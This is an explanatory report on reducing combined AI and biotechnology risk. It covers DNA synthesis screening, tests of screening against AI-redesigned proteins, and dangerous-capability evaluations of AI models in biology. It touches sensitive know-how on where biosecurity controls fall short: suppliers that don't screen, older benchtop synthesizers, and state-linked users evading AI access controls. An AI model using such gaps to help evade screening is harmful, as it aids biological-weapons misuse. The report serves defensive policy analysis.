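# Reducing combined risks from AI and biotechnology: the proposed measures, the evidence for them, and how a small jurisdiction can assess them

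## The combined risk and the measures proposed against it

Biotechnology is the use and alteration of living things, or of parts such as genes and proteins, for practical ends. Scientists now routinely use artificial intelligence (AI) models to search the literature, plan experiments, predict the shapes of proteins and propose new ones. Work that leads to a vaccine can also help someone cause disease. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Policy writers call knowledge and equipment dual-use when they can serve both purposes. They use biosecurity to mean stopping people from deliberately making, obtaining or releasing harmful biological agents, and biosafety to mean preventing accidents in legitimate research.

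Governments, AI developers and the companies that make DNA to order have responded with several kinds of measures. DNA suppliers check orders and customers. AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and limit who may use certain functions. Public-health agencies try to detect outbreaks sooner. Several of these measures predate today's AI models and would be worth having even if those models didn't exist.

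### Why policymakers consider AI and biotechnology together

Policymakers have long assumed that few people can make biological weapons. In June 2025 more than 50 experts met in Washington to discuss whether AI undermines that assumption, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes what they said. General-purpose AI may enable more people to make these weapons, because a chatbot can explain a concept, help with a plan and suggest why an experiment failed. The participants described this as lowering the barrier. They also saw a risk of raising the ceiling, meaning that software that designs biological parts could let a skilled team attempt things it previously couldn't.

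AI also strains controls designed for older technology. In synthesis screening, a supplier checks both the ordered sequence and the customer before making or shipping synthetic DNA or RNA. Screening has relied heavily on resemblance to known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that official guidance links to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. AI-designed sequences may resemble the known ones much less, so developers have had to adapt their screening software. Export controls work best on physical goods, but a model file can be sent across a border in seconds.

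AI also helps defend against biological threats. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends that the United States invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, and vaccine and treatment development, alongside safeguards for the models.

### General-purpose AI models and biological AI tools

A general-purpose AI model can answer questions and do tasks in many fields, which helps a person understand and plan. A familiar example is the large language model behind a chatbot, which learns from vast amounts of text. A biological AI tool learns from biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, and predicts or designs biological parts. This is a narrower technical job, usually done for someone who already knows what task to give the tool.

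This difference affects which controls can work. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse a harmful request because its wording may reveal its purpose, but a request to a model that works on genetic sequences has no such wording. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) therefore concludes that protection for biological tools has to come mostly from outside the model, through the choice of training data, checks on outputs and control over access.

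A handful of large companies build the leading general-purpose models, while a count that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 biological AI tools across 76 countries. Many of these tools come from university groups. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a policy toolkit from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that these groups value open publication and often lack the money to run a secure access service. If they release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, they can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it.

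The two kinds of AI are becoming harder to separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf, which can operate biological AI tools and laboratory equipment from instructions in plain language. A government that tests models one at a time may therefore misjudge what they can do in combination. There is little research on how much such agents help novices compared with experts. Designing a working protein, generating a whole genome and producing an organism with dangerous properties are separate achievements, so an impressive design does not amount to a weapon. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI design led all the way to a tested new human pathogen.

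### Lone actors, organized groups and states

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on AI risk analysis, credits the writer Holden Karnofsky with observing that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. The argument for worrying about lone actors starts from this observation. If AI gives the knowledge to people who already want to use such a weapon, this unplanned protection disappears.

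Chan and colleagues expect the benefit to vary by actor. A lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, and still has to do the physical work. An organized group can pool skills and equipment, so it can do more with the same information. A state is already highly capable, so its relative gain is smaller, but even a modest improvement may matter a great deal when specialists and advanced laboratories can make use of it. They also include insiders, who can use their position at a legitimate institution to get around checks that would stop a stranger.

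Recent cases suggest state involvement. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential attempts, between December and August, to use its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company saw "significant dual-use research efforts" associated with state actors of concern, who routinely evade its access controls, but did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, describes the cases more starkly in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers drawing on AI. Five cases from one company cannot show how common such attempts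 are. Anthropic also acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, but a policy aimed only at novices would overlook state-linked users.

### The stages from intention to harm

Batalis divides the path to biological harm into a planning phase, carried out on paper or on a screen, and a physical phase, in which a pathogen or toxin comes into existence. Six broad stages within these phases are enough to place the main types of measures.

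| Stage | What happens | Measures that act there | Who operates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone decides to cause harm | Visible ability to detect an attack and trace its source, as a deterrent | Public-health and security agencies |
| Information | They gather knowledge and make a plan | Dangerous-capability evaluations, model safeguards, controlled access to models and data, care in publishing | AI developers, research funders, journals |
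| Materials | They seek equipment, supplies and biological material | Synthesis screening, rules on possessing dangerous pathogens, export controls | DNA suppliers, equipment makers, regulators |
| Production | They carry out laboratory work | Checks on customers of laboratory services, human review of experiments, biosafety rules | Laboratories and service companies |
| Release | A harmful agent reaches people | Intelligence and police work against attacks, containment against accidents | Security agencies, laboratories |
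| Response | An outbreak spreads or stops | Disease surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines, treatments, medical supplies | Public-health agencies and hospitals |

Real projects go back and repeat steps, so the order in the table is only a guide. AI safeguards cover little of the path, and they don't affect someone who learns from textbooks. Synthesis screening applies to customers whether or not they used AI, though Batalis warns against relying on it to prevent every biological risk. Response deals with whatever gets past the earlier stages. It also affects intent, since a person who expects to fail or be caught has less reason to begin.

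The experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists favored defense in depth, which means using several different measures so that one can stop what another misses. They considered measures outside the AI model, such as synthesis screening, the most practical to strengthen at present.

Batalis also traces how a legitimate researcher's work could end in an accident. In this case there is no hostile intent to deter, and checking the customer's identity achieves little because the customer is genuine. Staff training, containment and institutional review matter far more. A government should therefore decide whether it is trying to prevent accidents or deliberate misuse before it chooses a rule.

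### The dispute over the size of the risk

Specialists disagree about how much AI adds to the danger, and much of the disagreement concerns what has kept biological attacks rare.

One camp sees expertise as the main barrier to making biological weapons. On this view, published science already contains much of the relevant information, but beginners lack the ability to find it, combine it and correct mistakes. AI now offers help with all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a test in which a model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, signed by prominent AI researchers and biologists. The statement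 warns that AI tools could make it possible to design pathogens more dangerous than natural ones, perhaps within a few years if guardrails are insufficient, though it acknowledges that the timing is uncertain.

Many security officials share the concern. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom were current or former US government employees. According to Bettelheim and Owens, 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases, or will within two to three years, the risk that someone will develop a bioweapon. This figure reflects informed concern among people from many specialties, but does not measure the risk itself. Biosecurity experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* likewise expected the risk to increase substantially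 if language models achieved certain test results.

Others see laboratory work as the barrier. Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist, argues in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that AI helps people acquire knowledge faster but does not do the physical work for them, and that this will not change for the foreseeable future. Past cases give her argument some support, as a background paper for the 2025 roundtable notes that most attempts by non-state actors failed because the work proved too complex. Controlled trials also support it, since they found larger gains on digital tasks than on physical ones. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

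Chan and colleagues, however, cite an analysis arguing that the literature overstates the barrier of tacit knowledge, the know-how acquired through practice. They also expect automated laboratories to take over some of the work that now requires trained people. Trial results also become outdated quickly. One roundtable participant observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. Results from mid-2025 models are already a weak guide to the models of late 2026. New studies are hard to run because directly measuring how much AI helps with a weapon could break national security law or a treaty, and publishing the results could do harm, so researchers usually test harmless tasks instead.

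On the evidence so far, the laboratory view best fits a beginner working alone. It fits a trained team much less well, because the team already has practical skill and would use AI mainly to save time. It is unclear how long the view will hold, even for beginners. The roundtable advised against overconfidence in either direction, because an impressive answer from a model may not translate into real-world capability, and today's bottlenecks may not last.

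A third group considers outbreaks of any origin. Natural epidemics and laboratory accidents happen without AI and call for many of the same defenses. Batalis treats strong public-health infrastructure as an important defense however an outbreak begins, and some roundtable participants spoke of "no-regret" capacity. This is a good argument for surveillance and response, and a government can act on it without waiting for the other two groups to agree. It is a weaker argument for prevention, because surveillance of patients helps only once someone is ill, and testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities does nothing about a natural epidemic. How much to spend on prevention still depends on how large one thinks the AI risk is.

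### Questions to ask of any measure

A proposal to stop "malicious actors" should specify which actors it would stop, and at which stage. Batalis suggests that restrictions on a chatbot may deter less motivated users, or people who don't realize they are asking for something harmful, even if committed users get around them. Anthropic's experience with state-linked users suggests that access controls need more than a basic check.

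Assessing a measure includes working out what it adds to existing ones. For a model safeguard, this means comparing what a person could learn from the model without the safeguard with what they could learn from published papers, search engines and models already available for download. For a new national rule on DNA orders, it means comparing the checks the rule would require with those foreign suppliers already make. A new measure that overlaps with an old one can still be worth having, provided the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

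The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that overreaching regulation could slow innovation in medicine and AI, while weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. Regulation can also burden some organizations more than others. Suppliers must establish a customer's identity, credentials and purpose to verify them, and Batalis notes that this is harder when the customer is a startup or a small, little-known international institution. Limits on biological AI tools may affect poorer laboratories most, because some use the tools in place of expensive equipment and experiments.

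Some measures are easier to check than others. The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits biological weapons, has no verification protocol, and Chan and colleagues observe that digital and biological materials are far harder to account for than the material in nuclear weapons. Individual measures are easier to test. An authorized tester can place harmless trial orders with a DNA supplier, an outside evaluator can test a model, and a health agency can run an exercise. The results don't have to be perfect for a measure to be useful. Batalis argues that oversight based on an incomplete list of pathogens still reduces risk compared with no oversight. But unless a government can get the results from someone other than the measure's operator, it has to rely on the operator's claim that the measure works.

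## Tests of DNA synthesis screening

The simplest test of synthesis screening is to send the same sequences to every supplier and count how many each one misclassifies. This tests only the software, not the people who check customers and decide what to do about suspicious orders. Those people account for most of the cost of screening.

### From order to shipment

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes the process in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes much the same steps in its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024).

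When an order arrives, the supplier establishes who the customer is. DSIT expects it to collect the customer's name and address, a statement of what the material is for, and at least one further piece of evidence, such as a publication record or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. The supplier keeps this information for repeat orders and asks the customer to update it at least every 18 months.

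Software compares the order itself with known sequences of concern, usually by a method called best match. For each short stretch of the order, the software finds the closest known sequence. It flags the order if that sequence belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless the stretch also occurs in an unregulated organism. Without that exception it would flag much ordinary DNA, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. HHS set the minimum length for screening at 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, and recommended moving to 50 by October 2026. DSIT chose 50 from the start. The lower limit covers shorter pieces, but these carry less information, so it is harder to tell whether they are dangerous.

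When screening flags an order, a reviewer asks the customer about the project and looks for signs of a real research program, such as a grant number, a research plan or proof that the institution has approved the work. Often this is the only consequence of the flag. HHS tells suppliers to ask only for professional information unless they need personal details to establish identity. The Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists warning signs, including a customer whose identity the supplier cannot confirm and a proposed use that doesn't fit the customer's job.

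If the answers leave doubts, HHS advises the supplier to refuse the order and report it to the FBI. British suppliers report to the Metropolitan Police. HHS also wants suppliers to keep a record of any order containing a sequence of concern for at least three years, and for longer, such as eight years, where this isn't a burden. The record shows who the customer was, what they ordered and where the package went, which would help investigators if the material were later misused.

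The reviewer's decision is the least standardized part of screening. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of a legitimate customer. For example, there is no agreement on whether a scientist must have published on a pathogen before ordering part of it, or whether a company registration is enough for a diagnostics startup. Suppliers decide case by case, and two careful suppliers can reach different answers. The paper also suggests that a second person, ideally the institution's biosafety officer, approve flagged orders, which would help guard against insiders.

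Many large suppliers already do most of this by choice. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to a common screening protocol, grew from five members in 2009 to 34 by 2025. But screening is still mostly voluntary and uneven, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). A US policy of November 2026 will, however, require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen.

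### Why nearly all flags are harmless

Two figures describe how well screening software performs. Sensitivity is the share of concerning orders it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless orders it flags. Both are needed, because a program that flagged every order would have a sensitivity of 100% but be useless.

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a supplier receives 100,000 orders and should refuse only one of them. If its screening software has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of harmless orders, it will flag about 1,000 of the 99,999 harmless ones. Even if it also flags the concerning order, about 99.9% of all flags will be false, because harmless orders so heavily outnumber concerning ones.

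If each review takes an hour, reviewing these flags would take one full-time specialist about six months. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would save about 900 of the 1,000 hours. Raising the sensitivity from 95% to 99% would make screening more likely to catch the one dangerous order, but it wouldn't reduce the review time. A supplier therefore has a commercial reason to reduce false alarms, while most of the benefit of higher sensitivity goes to the public.

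The invented 1% is close to what one developer found. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes how the screening tool SecureDNA performed when its makers ran it on real orders. Over 99% of sequences passed. Every flagged gene was closely related to a listed hazard, so none of the flags were random errors. The most likely customer was still a laboratory that studies such pathogens, but better software cannot remove these flags, because the software was, in a sense, right about the sequence. SecureDNA therefore lets approved researchers attach a digital exemption to their orders, so that legitimate work doesn't wait for a reviewer.

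Someone has to approve those researchers, however, and checking people costs more than checking sequences. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a roadmap that staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, notes that free sequence-screening software already exists. It cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at equal or better accuracy. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so if each order needed its own check, human review would add 7% to 20% to the price and AI-assisted review less than 2%. The saving may be smaller for flagged orders that are difficult to assess, because judging whether an experiment needs a particular sequence takes specialist knowledge. Rose and colleagues say that specialists' wages put suppliers who screen at a commercial disadvantage. This disadvantage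 grows as DNA gets cheaper, because review makes up more of the price.

False alarms also weaken security. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, warn that reviewers who face too many grow tired and may miss a real threat. On the benefits of screening, IFP cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 to society for every £1 spent. Nearly all of that return comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions about how likely they are.

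### Tests with AI-designed sequences

Researchers led by Microsoft tested how well screening software detects proteins of concern that have been redesigned with AI (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Science, 2025). The software then in use missed many of the redesigned versions.

The researchers delayed publishing the study until developers had updated their software and the fixes were in wide use. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how they borrowed this practice from computer security, where people who discover a flaw keep it confidential until it is fixed. For ten months, the researchers worked privately with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organizations and policymakers to improve detection.

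They also restricted access to the data. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive material in tiers by hazard level. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee decides whether to grant it, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Some of the people Microsoft consulted had argued for full publication so that anyone could repeat the work. Under the compromise, only outsiders whom the committee accepts can check the result.

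The original finding is more alarming if the redesigned proteins would have worked, but the study tested detection only on a computer and produced no toxins. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did separate laboratory work with Microsoft and the supplier Twist Bioscience, using safe proteins as stand-ins. The AI-redesigned versions had predicted structures similar to the originals but did not necessarily keep their function. This suggests that a sequence that escaped the software in 2025 may well have encoded a protein that didn't work. IFP agrees for now but doubts this will remain true, because the design tools in the study dated from about 2023.

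A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), examined four repaired tools. Two reliably detected short pieces of AI-redesigned proteins without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. This is good evidence that the weakness was repairable, though it is not quite independent, because Horvitz is also at Microsoft. The results cover only the current versions of these four tools, so they offer no reassurance about suppliers that use other tools or haven't installed the update.

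The repair is also not permanent. Five months later, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents' growing abilities may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are updated further. They work for Sentinel Bio, which has advocated screening for years, and they say they would give it lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped. A customer or government comparing suppliers should ask when each last updated its software and who has tested it since.

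### Common test sets

If one supplier tests its screening software on easy cases and another uses hard ones, their results are not comparable, even if both report 98% accuracy. NIST, the US government's measurement agency, has tried to solve this by giving everyone the same test cases.

Laird and colleagues describe the first test. NIST assembled 999 sequence fragments, about half of them concerning and half harmless, and six screening tools sorted them without seeing the labels. Each tool flagged at least 95% of the concerning fragments (its sensitivity) and labeled at least 97% of all fragments correctly (its accuracy). All six agreed with NIST on 92% of the fragments, and when there was disagreement, it usually came from only one tool.

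Most of the disagreements came from unclear rules. Official guidance does not cover every case, so developers had made different choices about which genes count as dangerous and which databases to search. An earlier version of one tool raised too many false alarms, but the tool came into line with the others after its developers joined discussions about common definitions. This is encouraging for a regulator, because writing a clearer definition is easier than inventing a better algorithm. However, NIST deliberately chose clear-cut cases, so a tool that handles them well may still struggle with ambiguous or newly designed sequences.

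NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a monthly version that the agency has run for suppliers since August 2025. Each set has 1,000 sequences: 200 concerning, 200 harmless and 600 that don't count toward the score. Suppliers get the set through one of three partner organizations, mark each sequence "flag" or "no flag" and return their answers. As of July 2026, median sensitivity was 96.75% and median accuracy was 97.88%. If accuracy covers the 400 graded sequences, these medians imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 1%.

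To pass, a supplier needs a sensitivity above 95% and an accuracy above 75%. The accuracy threshold is low enough that a supplier that caught all 200 concerning sequences could wrongly flag almost half of the harmless ones and still pass. In the example above, that rate of false alarms would mean nearly 50,000 reviews instead of 1,000. The pass mark is meant to identify suppliers that miss concerning sequences, so anyone who wants to know how often a supplier will delay ordinary research has to ask for its false-alarm rate separately.

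NIST has also observed the whole process as a customer. It placed twelve orders for genetic material to use in reference standards for diagnostic tests, including some material from viruses that screening should flag. Suppliers asked follow-up questions about nine orders and processed the other three without any. A supplier that asked no questions might not have screened the order, but it might also have judged the sequence safe or recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. Practice varied a great deal, which a test set alone would not have revealed.

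### Why a supplier's own statement is weak evidence

A supplier gains little from screening well, because it pays for screening that mainly benefits the public. If someone did misuse its product, investigators might never trace the DNA back to it. A 2024 US framework required suppliers only to declare that they screened. According to IFP, independent testers later found that some suppliers that said they screened did not do it well enough. Most of those studies are unpublished, to avoid revealing which suppliers are weak, and IFP's writers worked on one of them. Critics also disputed the methods of a 2025 study that reached a similar conclusion. It is credible that some suppliers screen inadequately, but outsiders cannot reliably estimate how common the problem is.

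Membership in the industry consortium is slightly better evidence than a declaration. As of 2024, the consortium audited a company's screening only when the company joined, so membership was evidence only that the company had once met the standard. NIST's monthly test is better evidence because all suppliers get the same questions and someone else marks the answers. But suppliers know they are being tested and run the test themselves, and NIST receives only anonymous results. The most informative test is a harmless trial order that the supplier does not recognize as a test, because it covers the software, the customer check and the reviewer's decision together under ordinary working conditions.

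Publishing the results of such tests would help responsible customers avoid suppliers that did badly, but it would also help buyers who want to evade screening find them. DSIT encourages suppliers that follow its guidance to say so on their websites. IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, because a list also shows who is missing from it. Both positions make sense for a voluntary system. Where the law requires every supplier to screen, a malicious buyer has to assume that they all do, and a regulator can keep individual test results confidential and act on the poor ones.

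### Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030

Sentinel Bio has tried to say how much screening would be enough. By 2030, it wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It adds the conditions that DNA stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and that outsiders be unable to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

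The coverage target draws on a model that Sentinel Bio built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. The model follows a person who wants to buy dangerous DNA. They may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, or order from one that does. A supplier that catches them may report them, and if nobody stops them they may try again. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, because a determined buyer could go elsewhere. Above 50% to 60%, the effectiveness of screening rose much faster as coverage increased. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the probabilities in the model have to be estimates. The overall relationship between coverage and effectiveness is therefore more trustworthy than the result at any particular level of coverage, and the model's developers say that nothing special happens at exactly 80%.

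Even if the world met both targets, many dangerous orders would get through. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random succeeds 28% of the time. IFP responds that screening also deters people and exposes them to the police. It points to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for cars. Car thefts fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars would lead the police to them.

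The comparison holds only if suppliers report the orders they refuse. A thief who chose the wrong car risked arrest, but a buyer who chooses the wrong supplier risks nothing if the supplier declines the order without telling anyone. Without reporting and record keeping, the case for screening only some suppliers' orders is much weaker.

The target is based on the number of companies, so a tiny supplier counts as much as a market leader. This makes sense for security because a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. For the same reason, coverage remained a problem in 2024 even though consortium members already represented most of the market. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union, so rules in a few places could reach most suppliers.

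IFP puts getting more suppliers to screen ahead of improving detection of AI-designed sequences. As long as many suppliers don't screen, a person can avoid screening without using AI. That order of priority seems right for governments. Software developers can work on detection in the meantime, and they would be unwise to wait, given how quickly the design tools are improving.

### Orders placed elsewhere, benchtop synthesizers and unfamiliar designs

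HHS recommends that suppliers consider everything a customer has ordered over time, but a supplier can't see what the customer has ordered from other suppliers. DSIT lists this among the problems that still need a method.

The proposed solution is for suppliers to send information about flagged orders to a common clearinghouse, which would look for patterns that no single company could see. Early efforts to build one have begun. The main obstacle is confidentiality, since a sequence may be a customer's most valuable trade secret, and DSIT wants any such system to comply with data-protection and intellectual-property law. A shared credential might be easier to introduce. Researchers would prove their legitimacy once and use the proof with every supplier, which would save everyone money and could also reveal suspicious activity across suppliers. Either system works only if most suppliers join,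 so it depends on the same coverage that Sentinel Bio is trying to achieve.

A laboratory that owns a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without placing an order that a supplier would see, so the controls have to apply to the machine and its sale. DSIT recommends that manufacturers sell only to customers they have verified, build in sequence screening and a check on who is operating the machine, and keep track of the machine if it is transferred. The screening database must not be stored on the device in a form that a user could extract.

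Machines already in use are harder to deal with. In comments to Science, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the new US policy covers only new machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). DSIT partly addresses this by asking manufacturers whose machines run only on their own chemicals to verify everyone who buys those chemicals, including people who bought the machine before the guidance existed. This doesn't cover machines that run on generic supplies. Few machines are in use so far, and IFP argues that adding controls now would be far easier than refitting thousands later. Yet in November 2026 Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody working full-time on the problem.

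Any screening method that relies on a list has trouble with unfamiliar designs. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026), a small early study, required a similarity-based screener to keep its miss rate low and then tested it on toxins from families it had never encountered. The screener could meet the requirement only by flagging everything, including harmless sequences. A screener that combined several kinds of evidence missed none of the toxins and raised no false alarms in nine of ten trials. Its mathematical guarantee was far weaker, allowing for a miss rate somewhere between 24% and 49%, which Hasan attributes to a shortage of data rather than to the algorithms.

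Many specialists want the software to predict what a protein would do as well as check for resemblance. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, a 2026 paper whose contributors include NIST scientists, tool developers and suppliers, Able, Alexanian and colleagues argue that this is feasible because working proteins must meet physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. They would keep the existing software and add models for particular functions, starting with toxins, the easiest case, and then covering the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease. Watermarks in AI-designed proteins might also help suppliers recognize some designs, but only if the design tool adds them.

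Function-based screening is at an early stage. Developers don't share a definition of a dangerous function or a standard way to test their models, and they have few experimental measurements to train them on. Function can be measured on a large scale. NIST and two partners tested about 40,000 AI-generated variants of enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, in just over two months. But publishing similar data on hazardous functions would be dangerous, so Able and colleagues propose that secure research institutions produce the data and build the models, and that screening companies and DNA suppliers use the finished models.

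## Tests of what AI models can do in biology

Developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to assess whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. NIST can score a screening tool because it knows which sequences in its test set are concerning, but evaluators have no known answers for this question, so they give the model safer tasks that require some of the same knowledge. The leading models now outscore nearly all the experts who have taken the main tests, but these tests only partly show whether the models could guide a beginner through real laboratory work.

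### How an evaluation is built

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published with its September model, shows how the company decides what to test. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is practical laboratory know-how, including the ability to work out why an experiment has failed, so it tests models for that know-how. Most of the test questions come from legitimate laboratory work.

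Experts answer the same questions to provide a baseline. OpenAI sets the threshold for three of its four tests at roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts reach. GPT-6 Astra's results were as follows.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
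| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Developers train their models to decline some hazardous questions, including ones the models could have answered. In the last column, OpenAI therefore counts each refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on what the model knows. This matters most for the tacit-knowledge test, where the model scores below the threshold without the adjustment and above it with the adjustment. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had passed three of the four thresholds and treated it as High as a precaution. Without the adjustment, it would have passed two. Counting every refusal as correct is reasonable for a safety decision, but it gives a poor estimate of the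 model's ability.

Testers can avoid this guesswork if the developer gives them a version without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model from June 2026, both with and without safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that the version without safeguards set a new record on one hazardous design task, while the version meant for launch refused the task outright. The first result indicates what a user might obtain if every safeguard failed, while the second is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

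OpenAI also has a "Critical" threshold, for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process without human help. The four current tests for this involve predicting the results of biological experiments. Three of them use unpublished laboratory data, so the model cannot have memorized the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored below the thresholds set for all four tests. It came closest on ranking protein variants, where a perfect ranking would score 1. The model scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60, while a simple method based on a freely downloadable protein model scored 0.29. These thresholds are less firmly grounded than the ones for novices, because there is no obvious human score to base them on. OpenAI set them partly by asking outside experts, and says that this was difficult for the three newest tests.

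### Knowledge and troubleshooting questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the first test in the table, is one of the three that developers use most often, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The test covers methods that could have harmful uses but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

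Experts average only about 22%, even on questions in their own specialties and with internet access. The strict marking explains much of this. If a question has six statements and a virologist has a 78% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, the virologist would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). Someone with a 92% chance on each statement would score about 61%. A score nearly three times as high can therefore come from making about a third as many mistakes, which is still a large difference but smaller than the scores suggest.

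The 94% figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from this test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% in April 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the safety report and 29 countries nominated advisers, so governments take it seriously. However, the o3 result was ten months old when the report appeared. In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, which scored 52% and beat every expert who had taken the test. GPT-6 Astra reached 57.8% in September. The newest result, about 61%, comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2.

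Small differences between these scores mean little. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's result as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, after at least ten runs. A margin that narrow can only describe variation between runs. If the 322 questions are a random sample of the problems virologists face, a different sample could easily move a score by five points in either direction. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than that, but the three-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra is still weak evidence of a real improvement at virology. The 17-point rise since o3 is much stronger evidence.

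Newer models do not always score higher. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and graders mark the written answers against a list of required points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% in June, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62% three months later. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored lower on this test and on one of basic molecular biology methods, but higher on tests of virology and of human pathogens. SecureBio describes the overall results as mixed changes rather than a distinct jump.

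### Tasks for AI agents

Testers give an AI agent a goal, some software and a time limit to find out whether it can finish a piece of work, which a question-and-answer test can't show. SecureBio's ABC-Bench, for example, has three tasks that combine biology with programming. Chan and colleagues report that every agent tested on it beat the median expert. They also describe three laboratory experiments in which a robot followed instructions written by an AI model and correctly assembled DNA. These experiments are stronger evidence than a written answer, although the robot was already set up and the task was narrow.

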